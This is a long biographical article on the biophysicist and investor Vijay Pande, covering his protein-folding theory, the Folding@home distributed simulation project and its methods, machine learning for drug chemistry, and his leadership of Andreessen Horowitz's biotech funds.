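# Vijay Pande: biophysicist, founder of Folding@home and biotechnology investor

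## Training in physics and the protein folding problem, 1988 to 1999

Vijay Pande is an American biophysicist and venture capitalist. As a Stanford professor, he started Folding@home, which has simulated proteins on volunteers' computers since 2000. He later led the biology and health funds of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He left in 2025 and now helps run VZVC, a much smaller firm he co-founded with the investor Zack Werner.

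### Schooling and early jobs

Pande grew up in McLean, Virginia. In 1988, as a 17-year-old in his last year of high school, he entered the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national research competition, with a computer simulation of a space-based laser missile defence like the one proposed under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. He estimated that stopping 2,400 Soviet missiles would take 8,000 satellites armed with lasers, a result that counted against the programme. The project came fourth out of 1,339 entries and won him a $10,000 scholarship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists of the Past a Living Inspiration for Young Scholars*. Society for Science's *Westinghouse Science Talent Search 1988* confirms the placing. Asked, like the other finalists, to name the scientist he would most like to know, Pande picked Newton over Einstein because he felt Einstein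 had other people's work to build on.

After school he programmed for Naughty Dog, a game studio that became famous years later. He converted its *Keef the Thief* (1989) for the PC and the Amiga, and worked as a programmer and designer on *Rings of Power*, a game for the Sega Genesis console. Sources disagree about his position. *Vijay Pande*, a profile from insitro, a drug-discovery company on whose board he has sat, calls him the studio's first employee, while a profile from Coursera, which hosts online courses, calls him the third. Both conflict with the studio's recollections in PlayStation Blog's *Naughty Dog looks back at 20 years of PlayStation development* (2014), according to which the two founders did all the art, programming and design for ten years and hired nobody until they began work on the PlayStation. That account is also too simple, because the credits of *Rings of Power*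 include Pande. Perhaps he worked on contract. *Crash Bandicoot*, the hit that both profiles mention, came out in 1996, well after his time there.

Pande received a physics degree from Princeton in 1992 and a doctorate in physics from MIT in 1995, according to his Stanford University staff profile, *Vijay Pande*, and his entry in the university's course catalogue. Both sources are out of date on his jobs. The profile lists him as an adjunct professor but also still has him holding a named chair in chemistry and directing Folding@home. At Princeton he did undergraduate research with Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate known for the physics of disordered materials. He also took a lot of philosophy, as he recalled in *On 'Dark Talent', MOOCs, Universities, and Startups* (2014).

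Pande wrote his 1995 MIT thesis, *Freezing transition of heteropolymers*, under the physicist Toyoichi Tanaka, the only advisor listed in MIT's record. His Stanford profile also lists Alexander Grosberg, a polymer theorist then on leave from the Russian Academy of Sciences. Pande next went to Berkeley on a Miller Fellowship, a research post for young scientists, and worked under the physicist Daniel Rokhsar. The profile gives no dates for Berkeley, but he and Rokhsar dated a joint paper January 1998. By the time Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka published *Heteropolymer freezing and design*, a long review of his thesis subject, his address was Stanford's chemistry department.

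### The folding problem

A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds, into a chain in the order a gene specifies. In protein folding, the chain then takes on the three-dimensional shape in which it works, called its native state. An enzyme, for instance, works only after folding has brought together atoms that may be far apart along the chain. Misfolded proteins can stick together, and clumps of them occur in Alzheimer's and Huntington's diseases.

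It is not obvious how a protein chain reaches one particular shape. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, about 5 × 10^47. A chain that went through ten trillion shapes a second would need roughly 10^27 years to cover them all, yet many proteins of that size fold in well under a second. Biophysicists call the time needed for such a search the Levinthal time, after Cyrus Levinthal, who made the argument in the late 1960s.

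Protein folding raises the questions of why a chain favors one shape over so many others, which depends on the energies of those shapes, and how it finds a route to that shape quickly. Pande's doctoral work was mostly about the energies.

### Freezing and design

A heteropolymer, such as a protein, is a chain built from more than one kind of link. If all the links were identical, every tightly packed shape would have about the same energy. With different kinds of link, the energies differ because only some shapes put mutually attractive links side by side. At high temperature the chain still wanders among an enormous number of shapes, but when cooled enough, it gets stuck in one or a very few. Physicists call this freezing, and by the early 1990s many of them took it as a model of protein folding.

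Pande's work built on the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida devised in 1980 for spin glasses (magnets with a random mixture of forces between atoms). Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes applied it to proteins in 1987, and Eugene Shakhnovich and Alexander Gutin then reached much the same result starting from an explicit model of a chain. Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka's *Freezing Transition of Random Heteropolymers Consisting of an Arbitrary Set of Monomers*, from December 1994, generalised the theory to chains made from any assortment of links.

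The model makes one drastic assumption, that each shape's energy is an independent random draw from the same bell curve. If there are M shapes and the curve has standard deviation σ, roughly M × exp(−D²/2σ²) shapes are expected at an energy D below the average. This number falls to one when D reaches σ√(2 ln M), so a random chain will hardly ever have a shape with energy much lower than that.

Temperature decides how close to the floor the chain sits. At temperature T a shape at depth D gets a weight of exp(D/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiply the weight by the number of shapes available at that depth and the product peaks at D = σ²/kT. So the chain sinks as it cools, and it hits the floor when σ²/kT = σ√(2 ln M), or

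kT = σ/√(2 ln M).

Below this temperature the chain is frozen because it has already reached its lowest available energy. A 27-link chain, for example, can fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in about 100,000 ways, which puts the lowest energy 4.8σ below the average and the freezing point at kT ≈ 0.21σ. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the subject (2011), the number of possible shapes, M, is a constant raised to the power of the chain's length. The spread of energies, σ, also grows with length, and the two effects cancel, so a longer chain of the same material freezes at the same temperature.

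The same notes describe a serious defect in this account of proteins. The few shapes near the lowest energy have little in common. To get from one to another, the chain must break most of its contacts and cross high energy barriers, so it slows down just as it approaches freezing. It is largely chance which of these shapes the chain gets stuck in, whereas a given protein sequence folds into the same shape each time, usually quickly.

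The remedy is to assume that the sequence is not random, and that evolution or a chemist has chosen the order of links so that one particular shape has an energy well below the floor. In *Understanding protein folding*, Plotkin and Onuchic (2002) describe a clear gap between the energy of this native state and the lowest energy that a random sequence would reach. The gap lets the chain fold while it is still warm enough to move. If the native state lies x times as far below the average energy as the floor does, then for a long chain the folding temperature is x + √(x² − 1) times the freezing temperature. When x is 1.25, the folding temperature is exactly twice the freezing temperature.

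The gap also makes folding reliable. If the native state of the 27-link chain lies 6σ below the average energy, the gap is 1.2σ. Even at the temperature where a random chain would freeze into one of several shapes of nearly equal energy, the designed chain is about 300 times as likely to be in its native shape as in the closest competing one. In their 1995 paper *How Accurate Must Potentials Be for Successful Modeling of Protein Folding?*, Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka called such a gap "necessary for reliable folding".

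In sequence selection, theorists hold a chain in the target shape and change the order of its links until the energy is low. Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka proposed a more chemical procedure, imprinting, in which loose links settle next to neighbours they attract before joining into a chain. In the approximation the group used, the two methods were mathematically equivalent.

The random energy model treats a protein as a list of energies, one for each shape, and assumes that these energies are independent. Pande's group was among those who questioned this assumption. In 1996, Pande, Grosberg and colleagues examined it in *Is Heteropolymer Freezing Well Described by the Random Energy Model?* The assumption cannot be strictly true, because two shapes that differ by one small rearrangement share most of their contacts, and so most of their energy. The model works only if such similar shapes are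 rare.

For 27-link and 36-link chains packed into small blocks, similar shapes are rare, and the lowest-energy shapes overlapped no more than shapes picked at random. The group then studied 64-link chains in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each chain had to fill one small subcube before entering the next, as a crude stand-in for the local coils and sheets of real proteins. The group calculated the energy of every such shape for 1,000 sequences. This time the lowest-energy shapes did resemble one another, and the model failed. The model also looked doubtful for energies estimated from real amino acids, and the group called its validity for proteins "questionable".

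I find the test on a designed sequence the most interesting of these results

In the pure random energy model, design lowers the energy of the target shape and leaves the energy of every other shape unchanged. In the simulation, it lowered the energy of every shape, roughly in proportion to the number of contacts that shape shared with the target. This makes proteins harder to design, because similar shapes drop in energy along with the target. But it also helps the chain fold, because the lower energy of partly correct shapes guides it toward the target. Without that energy advantage, folding would be a blind search and would take the Levinthal time.

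The random energy model has nevertheless lasted as a rule of thumb. The 2020 paper *Protein design under competing conditions for the availability of amino acids* uses it to judge which chains can be designed. The number of kinds of link must be greater, roughly, than the number of shapes each link can take.

### From lattices to atoms

At Berkeley, Pande turned to the route a protein takes as it folds. In *Folding pathway of a lattice model for protein folding*, Pande and Rokhsar (1998) simulated a chain whose links sit on the points of a grid and whose sequence folds quickly to a definite native shape. Each run had a different starting shape and different thermal jostling, so no two were alike, but hundreds of folding events revealed a common pathway. The chain passed through partly folded intermediates that were stable for a while, and the shapes at the critical point of the reaction shared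 a core.

A grid model doesn't represent individual atoms, and its moves don't correspond to definite lengths of time. Molecular dynamics is the usual tool for simulating how atoms move over physical time. The program starts with the position and velocity of every atom in the protein, and often in the surrounding water. It computes the force on each atom from stretched bonds, electric charges and close contacts, then uses Newton's second law to calculate the acceleration. It moves all the atoms forward by a tiny time step and repeats the process. One continuous run is called a trajectory.

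The simulation steps have to be very short because the fastest vibrations in a protein take only about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^−15 seconds). A typical step is 2 femtoseconds, so 10 microseconds of motion takes 5 billion steps. A computer that managed ten steps a second would need nearly 16 years. Adding processors helps only to a point, because each step starts from the positions that the previous one produced. Ten microseconds is also fast for protein folding. A protein that takes a millisecond on average to fold from an unfolded state would need around 500 billion steps for a typical folding event, and the grid study's conclusions were based on hundreds of events.

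Much of this computation is unnecessary if only the final shape is needed. Structure prediction takes a sequence and returns the positions of the atoms in the folded protein, but doesn't show how the protein folded. Simulating the pathway is meant to show the order in which parts form, how long each stage lasts and where folding can go wrong. Neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from data, have greatly improved structure prediction, but Ooka, Liu and Arai (2022), in *The Wako-Saitô-Muñoz-Eaton Model for Predicting Protein Folding and Dynamics*, still describe working out folding mechanisms as challenging.

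Some biologists doubt the whole physical approach. In *Is Protein Folding a Thermodynamically Unfavorable, Active, Energy-Dependent Process?*, Sorokina, Mushegian and Koonin (2022) question whether the native state is the state of lowest free energy, as the theory of freezing and design assumes, though they concede that theirs is not the prevailing view. They also argue that attempts to predict folds and pathways from physical theory have failed for all but some very small proteins. In the late 1990s, very small, fast-folding proteins were in any case the only ones whose whole folding process researchers could consider simulating atom by atom.

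## Folding@home and the Stanford laboratory, 2000 to 2014

Pande started his research group at Stanford in 1999. Simulating protein folding in atomic detail required far more computing power than the group had, so it turned to volunteer computing, which splits a large calculation into pieces that run on computers lent by the public. *Folding@home*, a retrospective on the project by Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), traces the idea to Napster, the music-sharing service that used its members' computers instead of a costly central library.

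Folding@home opened to the public in October 2000, and after about a year more than 40,000 people had contributed 10,000 years of processor time. Volunteers were by then already lending their computers to SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of alien life. Folding@home has acknowledged that protein folding had seemed poorly suited to being divided among many computers in this way. Radio recordings are easy to cut into separate pieces, while each step of a folding simulation starts from the result of the step before.

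### From the server to the volunteer and back

A volunteer installed a program, at first a screen saver, that downloaded a work unit from the Stanford server. The work unit contained the positions of a protein's atoms and the settings for the next stretch of a molecular dynamics simulation. The volunteer's computer ran that stretch when it was otherwise idle and sent back the result with a digital signature so that the server could detect altered data. The server then made the next work unit from the returned positions.

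*Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (Larson, Snow and colleagues, 2009), an account of the project's early years, describes the ideal job as one that needed little memory and only about 100 kilobytes of data but took hours or days to compute. In the first simulations, each machine simulated 100 picoseconds, or 50,000 steps, before it reported back. Volunteers earned points for finished work and competed in teams.

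The group also ran a sister project, Genome@home, which applied the sequence design Pande had worked on as a doctoral student to known protein shapes. In 62 days, the project used about 3,000 processors to design 187,342 sequences for 253 shapes.

### Many short runs in place of one long one

Folding@home gained speed by running thousands of separate trajectories at once. Passing work units back and forth does not by itself make a single trajectory finish sooner, because each unit has to wait for the one before it.

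Suppose a protein has one unfolded state and one folded state, with a high energy barrier between them. It spends nearly all of its folding time waiting. The chain moves about in the unfolded state until a chance fluctuation carries it over the barrier, and the crossing itself is quick. If the chance of crossing in the next nanosecond is the same however long the chain has waited, a share e^(−t/τ) of chains is still unfolded after a time t, where τ is the folding time. Out of N separate runs of length t, the expected number that fold is

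N(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

For a protein with a folding time of 10 microseconds, 10,000 runs of 20 nanoseconds should produce about 20 folding events. Each run lasts only a five-hundredth of the folding time, but together they cover 200 microseconds. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the folding time from the number of runs that folded. If 20 did, the statistical error is roughly 22 per cent.

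Snow, Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in *Absolute comparison of simulated and experimental protein-folding dynamics* (*Nature*, 2002). They simulated mutants of BBA5, an artificial protein of 23 amino acids, in tens of thousands of trajectories of 5 to 20 nanoseconds each, for a total of 700 microseconds. The longest previous folding simulation had covered one microsecond of another small protein, villin, which hadn't folded completely. Martin Gruebele's laboratory in Illinois measured the folding of BBA5 itself by heating it suddenly with a laser and recording how quickly the balance of folded and unfolded molecules shifted. The simulations gave a folding time of about 6 microseconds, and the experiment gave about 7.5.

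That is impressive agreement for a calculation that started from the forces between atoms. But the longest runs were 300 times shorter than the predicted folding time, so the prediction depended heavily on the assumption that folding happens in a single random jump.

### Fersht's objection

Alan Fersht, a Cambridge chemist known for his experiments on protein folding, questioned that assumption in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. He accepted the arithmetic for a single jump. But folding begins with a series of smaller rearrangements, and a run that ends before these finish cannot show the protein folding in its usual way. In the few short runs where the protein does fold, it may have taken an unusual route with fewer or faster steps.

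Take a protein that folds in two successive steps of 5 microseconds each. Its average folding time is still 10 microseconds, but the chance that a run completes both steps within a time t is now

1 − e^(−t/s)(1 + t/s),

where s is 5 microseconds. For short runs this is close to (t/s)²/2, so halving the length of a run cuts its chance of folding to a quarter. In 10,000 runs of 20 nanoseconds the expected number of folding events falls from 20 to 0.08. The table divides the same 200 microseconds of simulation in different ways.

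| Runs from the unfolded state | Expected to fold, one 10-microsecond step | Expected to fold, two 5-microsecond steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 20 nanoseconds | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 of 200 nanoseconds | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 of 2 microseconds | 18.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 of 20 microseconds | 8.6 | 9.1 |

The bias toward unusual routes can be severe. Suppose 1 per cent of the molecules have a shortcut, a single step that takes 10 microseconds on average. In the 20-nanosecond runs, the shortcut produces an average of 0.2 folding events and the ordinary route 0.08. Anyone who did enough runs to collect a decent sample would conclude that about 70 per cent of molecules take the shortcut.

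Pande's group already knew about part of this problem. In 2001 Michael Shirts and Pande had calculated that separate runs lose efficiency when there are two barriers in a row. To remedy this, they coupled the runs, so that when one crossed a barrier, the server restarted all the others from its new position. The server treated an unusually large fluctuation in energy as the sign of a crossing. Fersht doubted that anyone could detect crossings reliably, and Larson and colleagues themselves called this "the most difficult scientific issue" they faced.

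The method's central hypothesis, in their account, was that the crossing itself takes only nanoseconds. In *Microsecond folding experiments and simulations*, Prigozhin and Gruebele (2013) later estimated that it takes about a microsecond for most fast-folding proteins, 50 times the length of the longest BBA5 runs. Gruebele had co-written the BBA5 study, so the estimate is unlikely to be biased against it. BBA5 may have been small enough to avoid the problem. Even so, a correct folding time is weak evidence that the simulated molecules took the right route.

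In their retrospective, Voelz and colleagues largely concede the point about intermediate steps. Even the simplest proteins turned out to have several intermediate states, some lasting much longer than a single simulation run.

### Markov state models

The laboratory responded by combining runs that each covered only part of the folding process. In the two-step example, if 5,000 runs of 20 nanoseconds start from the unfolded state, about 20 will reach the halfway shape. If another 5,000 start from the halfway shape, about 20 will fold. Each step therefore takes about 5 microseconds, and the whole process takes about 10. The total amount of computing is the same as before.

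A Markov state model extends this to thousands of shapes. It uses many short trajectories to map a molecule's main shapes and estimate the probabilities of moving between them. Nina Singhal, Christopher Snow and Pande published the laboratory's first work on such models in 2004, while other groups were developing similar ones.

To build a Markov state model, researchers sort the snapshots from all the trajectories into groups of similar shapes, called states. They choose a lag time, say 20 nanoseconds, and count how often a molecule in state i is in state j one lag time later. The counts give a table of probabilities, T. If p lists the share of molecules in each state now, the shares after n lag times are pTⁿ. With a 20-nanosecond lag, multiplying by T 50,000 times gives the shares after a millisecond. The model also shows which states the simulations have visited too rarely, and the server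 can start the next batch of runs there.

All this assumes that where a molecule goes next depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. The assumption fails if a state lumps together shapes with a barrier between them, because a molecule that entered on one side will tend to leave on that side. Researchers can then divide the states more finely, which requires more data, or lengthen the lag time, which requires longer runs but gives molecules time to cross the barrier.

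Researchers can partly check the assumption that the model is memoryless. Each eigenvalue λ of the table governs how fast one pattern of change dies away, and it corresponds to a process with a characteristic time of −L/ln λ, where L is the lag. In the two-step example, 99.6 per cent of the molecules in the halfway state are still there after 20 nanoseconds, so the characteristic time is −20/ln 0.996, or about 5,000 nanoseconds, as expected. A real process takes the same time whatever lag the researcher picks, so if the calculated time changes with the lag, the model is not yet memoryless.

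### Graphics chips and the PlayStation 3

Individual runs were also getting longer. Pande's laboratory was among the first to see that a graphics chip, which updates every pixel on a screen at once, could do the same for the atoms in a protein. The program's first version for graphics chips, released in 2006, ran 20 to 30 times faster than the version for ordinary processors, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*. The group's software for these chips grew into OpenMM, which many researchers outside the project use.

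In 2007 Sony and the laboratory brought Folding@home to the PlayStation 3, where it ran until November 2012. The console's processor suited this sort of calculation, and many consoles sat idle. In September 2007 the network reached one petaflop, a million billion operations a second, and Guinness World Records recognised it soon afterwards. According to the 2023 retrospective, the record was for the first petascale computer. The project's timeline lists it more narrowly, as the record for the most powerful distributed computing network. That description seems safer, because the network's total is the sum of what many separate machines do on separate jobs, while a supercomputer's processors can exchange data quickly enough to work on one job together.

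The length of a run mattered more to the dispute with Fersht than the record did. The BBA5 runs had stopped at 20 nanoseconds, but by 2010 graphics chips were producing runs of 40 microseconds, 2,000 times as long. Fersht had accepted that parallel runs were perfectly valid once they outlasted the early steps of folding, and the new runs could last that long.

### NTL9 and the Exacycle receptor study

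In *Molecular Simulation of ab Initio Protein Folding for a Millisecond Folder*, Voelz, Bowman and colleagues (2010) combined faster chips with Markov state models. They studied NTL9(1–39), a protein fragment of 39 amino acids that folds in about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly 200 times as long as BBA5 takes. The fragment folded in only a few of the trajectories. The researchers sorted the snapshots into 100,000 small groups of shapes and tried lag times from 1 to 32 nanoseconds. They found that the timescale of the slowest process levelled off at about a millisecond once the lag exceeded roughly 10 nanoseconds.

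The team then merged the small groups into 2,000 larger states to study the folding routes. The ten most used routes accounted for only about a quarter of the folding, and parts of the protein formed in different orders on different routes. This was less orderly than the common pathway Pande and Rokhsar had found in their grid model in 1998. Prigozhin and Gruebele think both descriptions are useful, because there are many low-energy routes, but small differences in energy strongly affect how often each is used, so one route often dominates.

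The folding time agreed with experiment to within a factor of two. I would not read much precision into that, since

 the simulations behind the model ran at 370 kelvin, close to the boiling point of water, and treated the water as a uniform background instead of as molecules.

The 2023 retrospective counts the simulation of NTL9 folding as the first of a process that takes milliseconds. The longest single run, however, covered only about 40 microseconds. Anton, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built solely for molecular dynamics, produced much longer single runs. *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* analyses one Anton trajectory of NTL9, 1.11 milliseconds long, in which the protein folds and unfolds. Because the trajectory is continuous, no assumption about memory is needed to join its parts. But even Anton could cover only a few milliseconds for chains of nearly 100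 amino acids, according to *Functional, pathogenic, and pharmacological roles of protein folding intermediates*, a 2023 review. Folding@home's researchers later modelled a protein of 86 amino acids that takes about 10 milliseconds to fold, as they describe in *Slow unfolded-state structuring revealed by simulation and experiment*.

Short runs also give little information about a protein's stability, because a protein that is folded 99.9 per cent of the time rarely unfolds. Folding@home's *Better folding through biased simulations* gives the example of Z34C, a small protein that folds in about 10 microseconds but takes nearly a millisecond to unfold. It never unfolded in ordinary runs that started from its folded state. Voelz's laboratory added runs with an artificial force that encouraged folding or unfolding, corrected for the force mathematically, and obtained rates and stabilities close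 to the measured ones.

By 2014 the laboratory was also applying the method to proteins that had already folded. Kai Kohlhoff, Pande and colleagues used Exacycle, Google's cloud computing platform, to study the β2-adrenergic receptor, a cell-membrane protein that responds to adrenaline. They simulated it with a drug that activates it, with one that suppresses it, and with neither. *A Study on the Robustness and Stability of Explainable Deep Learning*, which later reused the data, gives the total length of these short simulations as 2.15 milliseconds. Markov state models built from the simulations showed several routes between the receptor's inactive and active shapes, and the drugs changed which routes it favoured.

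Pande received the Irving Sigal Young Investigator Award in 2006 and the Biophysical Society's Michael and Kate Bárány Award in 2012, both for his simulation methods. His student Gregory Bowman won the American Chemical Society's Thomas Kuhn Paradigm Shift Award in 2010 for work on Markov state models.

### Bowman and the coronavirus

Pande continued to lead Folding@home for several years after he joined a16z in 2014. He then chose Bowman as his successor, according to WashU Medicine. The change happened in 2018 according to the retrospective, but in 2019 according to the project's timeline. Bowman ran the project from Washington University in St. Louis and later moved to the University of Pennsylvania.

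In February 2020 John Chodera's laboratory, one of the groups that share the Folding@home network, began simulating coronavirus proteins. Over the next month the number of active users rose from about 30,000 to more than a million, and the servers struggled to hand out work fast enough. On 25 March the network passed one exaflop, a billion billion operations a second. Voelz and colleagues call the network the first exascale computer, but *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* calls Frontier, a single installation, the first exascale supercomputer. Bowman admitted to WashU Medicine that "some traditional supercomputing folks" might object to the comparison.

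The best-known scientific result concerned the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. In *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale to predict dramatic spike opening and cryptic pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) found that the spike opens much wider than the available structures suggested. An open spike can attach to a cell, but it also exposes surfaces that antibodies recognise. Later experiments confirmed the wide opening, according to Folding@home. Pande did not co-author the study, though it relied on methods from his laboratory. Volunteers supplied only part of the computing. To capture the opening, the team ran about $70,000 of simulations on Microsoft's cloud, using an algorithm that repeatedly chose promising protein shapes as starting points for further simulations. Conventional simulations would have cost more than $3 million, by the retrospective's estimate.

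Volunteers' computers also helped rank tens of thousands of possible drugs for the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop a patent-free antiviral. In 2023 the resulting compounds were still moving toward clinical trials. Folding@home's timeline includes drug candidates for Alzheimer's disease and an improved immune protein for cancer treatment, but no approved medicine. The project has produced more methods and biological findings than treatments.

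### What AlphaFold replaced

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known protein structures, predicted protein shapes far more accurately than earlier programs. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the competition that tests such programs, said AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" structure prediction. Folding@home now agrees, and there is little reason left to simulate folding from scratch just to learn a typical protein's final shape.

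Folding@home's main aim, as Larson and colleagues had described it, was a predictive model of the folding process rather than the prediction of final structures. AlphaFold doesn't provide such a model, since it gives neither the route a protein takes as it folds nor the time folding takes. In *AlphaFold and Protein Folding*, Bowman (2024) also lists other remaining gaps, including proteins that switch between shapes and mutations that alter a protein's behaviour but leave the predicted structure unchanged. Bowman runs Folding@home and has an obvious interest in there being work left to do, but Ooka, Liu and Arai, writing from outside the project, also regarded folding mechanisms as unsolved.

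AlphaFold has made some of the work easier, because its predictions can serve as starting points for simulations of proteins whose structures nobody has measured. Most of the project's research had already moved from folding to how proteins move once folded. Simulating these movements can reveal cryptic pockets, hollows that open only briefly and to which a drug might bind. Bowman's group trained a neural network called PocketMiner on Folding@home simulations to predict where such pockets will form.

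A team at Microsoft has used Folding@home's data to train a model that imitates simulations with a fraction of the computing power, according to the project's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026). Unlike AlphaFold 2, the model is meant to reproduce the range of shapes a protein adopts, so it competes more directly with simulation and could take over part of the work that volunteers' computers do now. It still depends on simulations for training, and Folding@home's researchers already use it alongside their own simulations.

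## Machine learning, Andreessen Horowitz and VZVC, 2014 to 2026

While Folding@home simulated how molecules move, part of Pande's Stanford laboratory trained neural networks on chemists' existing measurements to predict how molecules behave. Most of the measurements were of small molecules that might become drugs. The first large study came out in 2015, the year Pande became a full partner at a16z.

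### Neural networks for drug chemistry

Drug companies begin by testing huge numbers of molecules for some useful effect, such as blocking an enzyme. Often only about one in a hundred passes, so a network trained on a single test, or assay, has few successes to learn from. In *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015), Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues from Pande's laboratory and Google trained one network on nearly 40 million measurements covering more than 200 biological targets. All the assays shared the network's early layers, which learned general features of molecules, and each assay had its own output.

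On 128 of the assays, the shared network's median score was 0.873, against 0.800 for random forests, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The score is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so the share of wrong rankings fell from 20 per cent to about 13. Adding assays and adding data each improved the results. But the learned features were of limited use on assays outside the training set, which is a drawback for anyone starting on a new disease. The team also divided the molecules at random, so a test molecule could have close chemical relatives in the training data, which makes any method look better than it is.

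Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues (2018) addressed the testing problem with *MoleculeNet*, a public collection of test data on more than 700,000 compounds. It lets researchers test a model on molecules whose chemical skeletons differ from those in its training data, which is harder and more realistic. Networks that learned their own description of a molecule usually did best, though they struggled when data were scarce or successes were rare. MoleculeNet became a standard benchmark despite errors in its data. The computational chemist Pat Walters pointed out in 2023 that one of its datasets, which records whether molecules enter the brain, lists some compounds twice with opposite answers.

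The 2015 network represented each molecule as a fixed checklist of chemical fragments, while the laboratory's later networks used a graph, in which atoms are points and bonds are lines between them. Each atom starts with numbers that describe it. In each round, the network updates every atom's numbers using those of the atoms bonded to it. After the last round, it adds up the numbers for all the atoms to describe the whole molecule.

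A toy version shows why the bonds matter. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain exactly the same atoms, but ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether a gas. Ignore the hydrogens, give each carbon a 0 and each oxygen a 1, and use the rule

new value = old value + ½ × (sum of the neighbours' values).

| Round | Ethanol (C–C–O) | Total | Dimethyl ether (C–O–C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
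| Start | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25, 1, 1.25 | 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 1 | 3.5 |

The totals start equal and then diverge. By the second round, the total for ethanol's far carbon also includes some information about the oxygen two bonds away. A real network uses a long list of numbers for each atom and learns the update rule from data.

Feinberg, Sur and colleagues (2018) extended the idea in *PotentialNet for Molecular Property Prediction*. Their network first passes information along the bonds inside each molecule, then between the drug and nearby atoms of its target protein. Finally, it sums the information from the drug's atoms alone to predict how tightly the two bind.

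A medicine has to bind tightly to its target, but the body also has to absorb it, carry it to the right place and clear it at a suitable rate. In 2020 Evan Feinberg, Pande and two Merck scientists used PotentialNet to predict these properties, and toxicity, from Merck's own measurements. Its predictions were more accurate than those of random forests, including for compounds unlike those it had trained on. By then Feinberg had started Genesis Therapeutics to develop drugs with the method, and a16z was among its first investors.

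### From visiting professor to head of the bio funds

a16z announced Pande as its first Distinguished Visiting Professor of Computer Science on 25 September 2014. Pande was on sabbatical from Stanford, and his job was to be the firm's contact for professors and graduate students who wanted to turn research into companies. He also advised on biology investments. On 18 November 2015 the firm made him a general partner in charge of a new $200 million fund. The money was new, from investors who already backed a16z, as Primack (2015), in *Software is now eating medicine*, reported. It was still a modest bet beside the firm's latest general fund of $1.5 billion, a comparison made in Xconomy's *New Bio Fund Partner Describes A16Z Investment Strategy* (2015).

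Three larger funds followed.

| Fund | Announced | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Fund I | November 2015 | $200 million |
| Bio Fund II | December 2017 | $450 million |
| Bio Fund III | February 2020 | $750 million |
| Bio + Health Fund IV | January 2022 | $1.5 billion |

In January 2025 the firm added a fund of up to $500 million with the drug company Eli Lilly. According to a16z's *Andreessen Horowitz Partners with Lilly to Launch First-of-Its-Kind Biotech Ecosystem Fund* (2025), the Bio + Health team would manage it and could invest in companies at any stage.

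Pande then handed leadership of the biotech team to Vineeta Agarwala, already one of its partners, and moved to a role focused on AI, according to Endpoints News' *Vijay Pande hands a16z biotech leadership to Vineeta Agarwala*. He left soon afterwards. Superscout, a directory that matches startups with investors, dates his departure to June 2025. In his farewell note, *A Personal Update*, Pande called the biotech practice "a speculative bet" that was now "thriving", and said he would turn to AI, healthcare and prevention.

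Sources give the size of the business Pande ran as either $3 billion or $4 billion. Pande himself gives the lower figure in *About Vijay Pande's Substack*, and it matches the money raised, since the four funds total $2.9 billion. Adding Lilly's fund brings the total to only $3.4 billion, so the higher figure probably counts the investments at their estimated current value, as venture firms often do when they state the assets they manage. Neither figure measures how much cash the investors got back.

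### Biology as engineering

Pande justified the funds by arguing that biology was changing from a science of discovery into a branch of engineering. The subtitle of his *How to Engineer Biology* contrasts billion-dollar bridges, which rarely fail, with billion-dollar drugs, which routinely do. A bridge engineer works with known materials and can calculate most of what will happen before construction, whereas a drug developer often learns only after years of work whether the basic idea is right. Pande reasoned that if biologists could design, test and revise as engineers do, each project would make the next one cheaper and more reliable.

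Pande made the financial version of the argument in 2015. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, a pattern called Moore's law after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Drug development has been getting exponentially more expensive, which the industry calls Eroom's law, Moore spelled backwards. In *When Software Eats Bio*, Pande (2015) said that a16z would back companies whose costs fell as computing's did, and was "not going to do anything associated with Eroom's". He also disliked the risk of side effects and the extra regulation that came with traditional biotech.

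That left three kinds of company. Some would apply machine learning to medical data such as X-rays. Others would sell what he called digital therapeutics, programmes that use an app and human coaches to treat conditions such as type 2 diabetes by changing patients' habits. The third kind, cloud biology companies, would let scientists write an experiment as a computer program and send it to a remote laboratory, where robots would carry it out. Pande thought this would make results easier to reproduce. He told of a student who spoiled an experiment after eating tuna for lunch, because amines on his breath got into the chemicals.

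Cloud biology was also meant to reduce how much investors had to risk. Pande said a traditional biotech company could need $100 million and five years before anyone knew whether its idea worked, whereas a startup that rented its laboratory could begin with $2 million or $3 million.

Some of his figures were optimistic. He said that reading a human genome, which had cost about $3 billion in the Human Genome Project, now cost $300, but the US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost at a little under $1,500 in late 2015. His general point holds, since the cost fell enormously on either figure.

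Cheap computing lowers the cost of the early steps, but most of the time and much of the risk come later, when companies test drugs in people. Moderna, for example, settled on the sequence of its coronavirus vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Designing a vaccine that quickly is about as close to engineering as medicine has come. Manufacturing and trials took another eleven months, even though they moved extraordinarily fast, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December.

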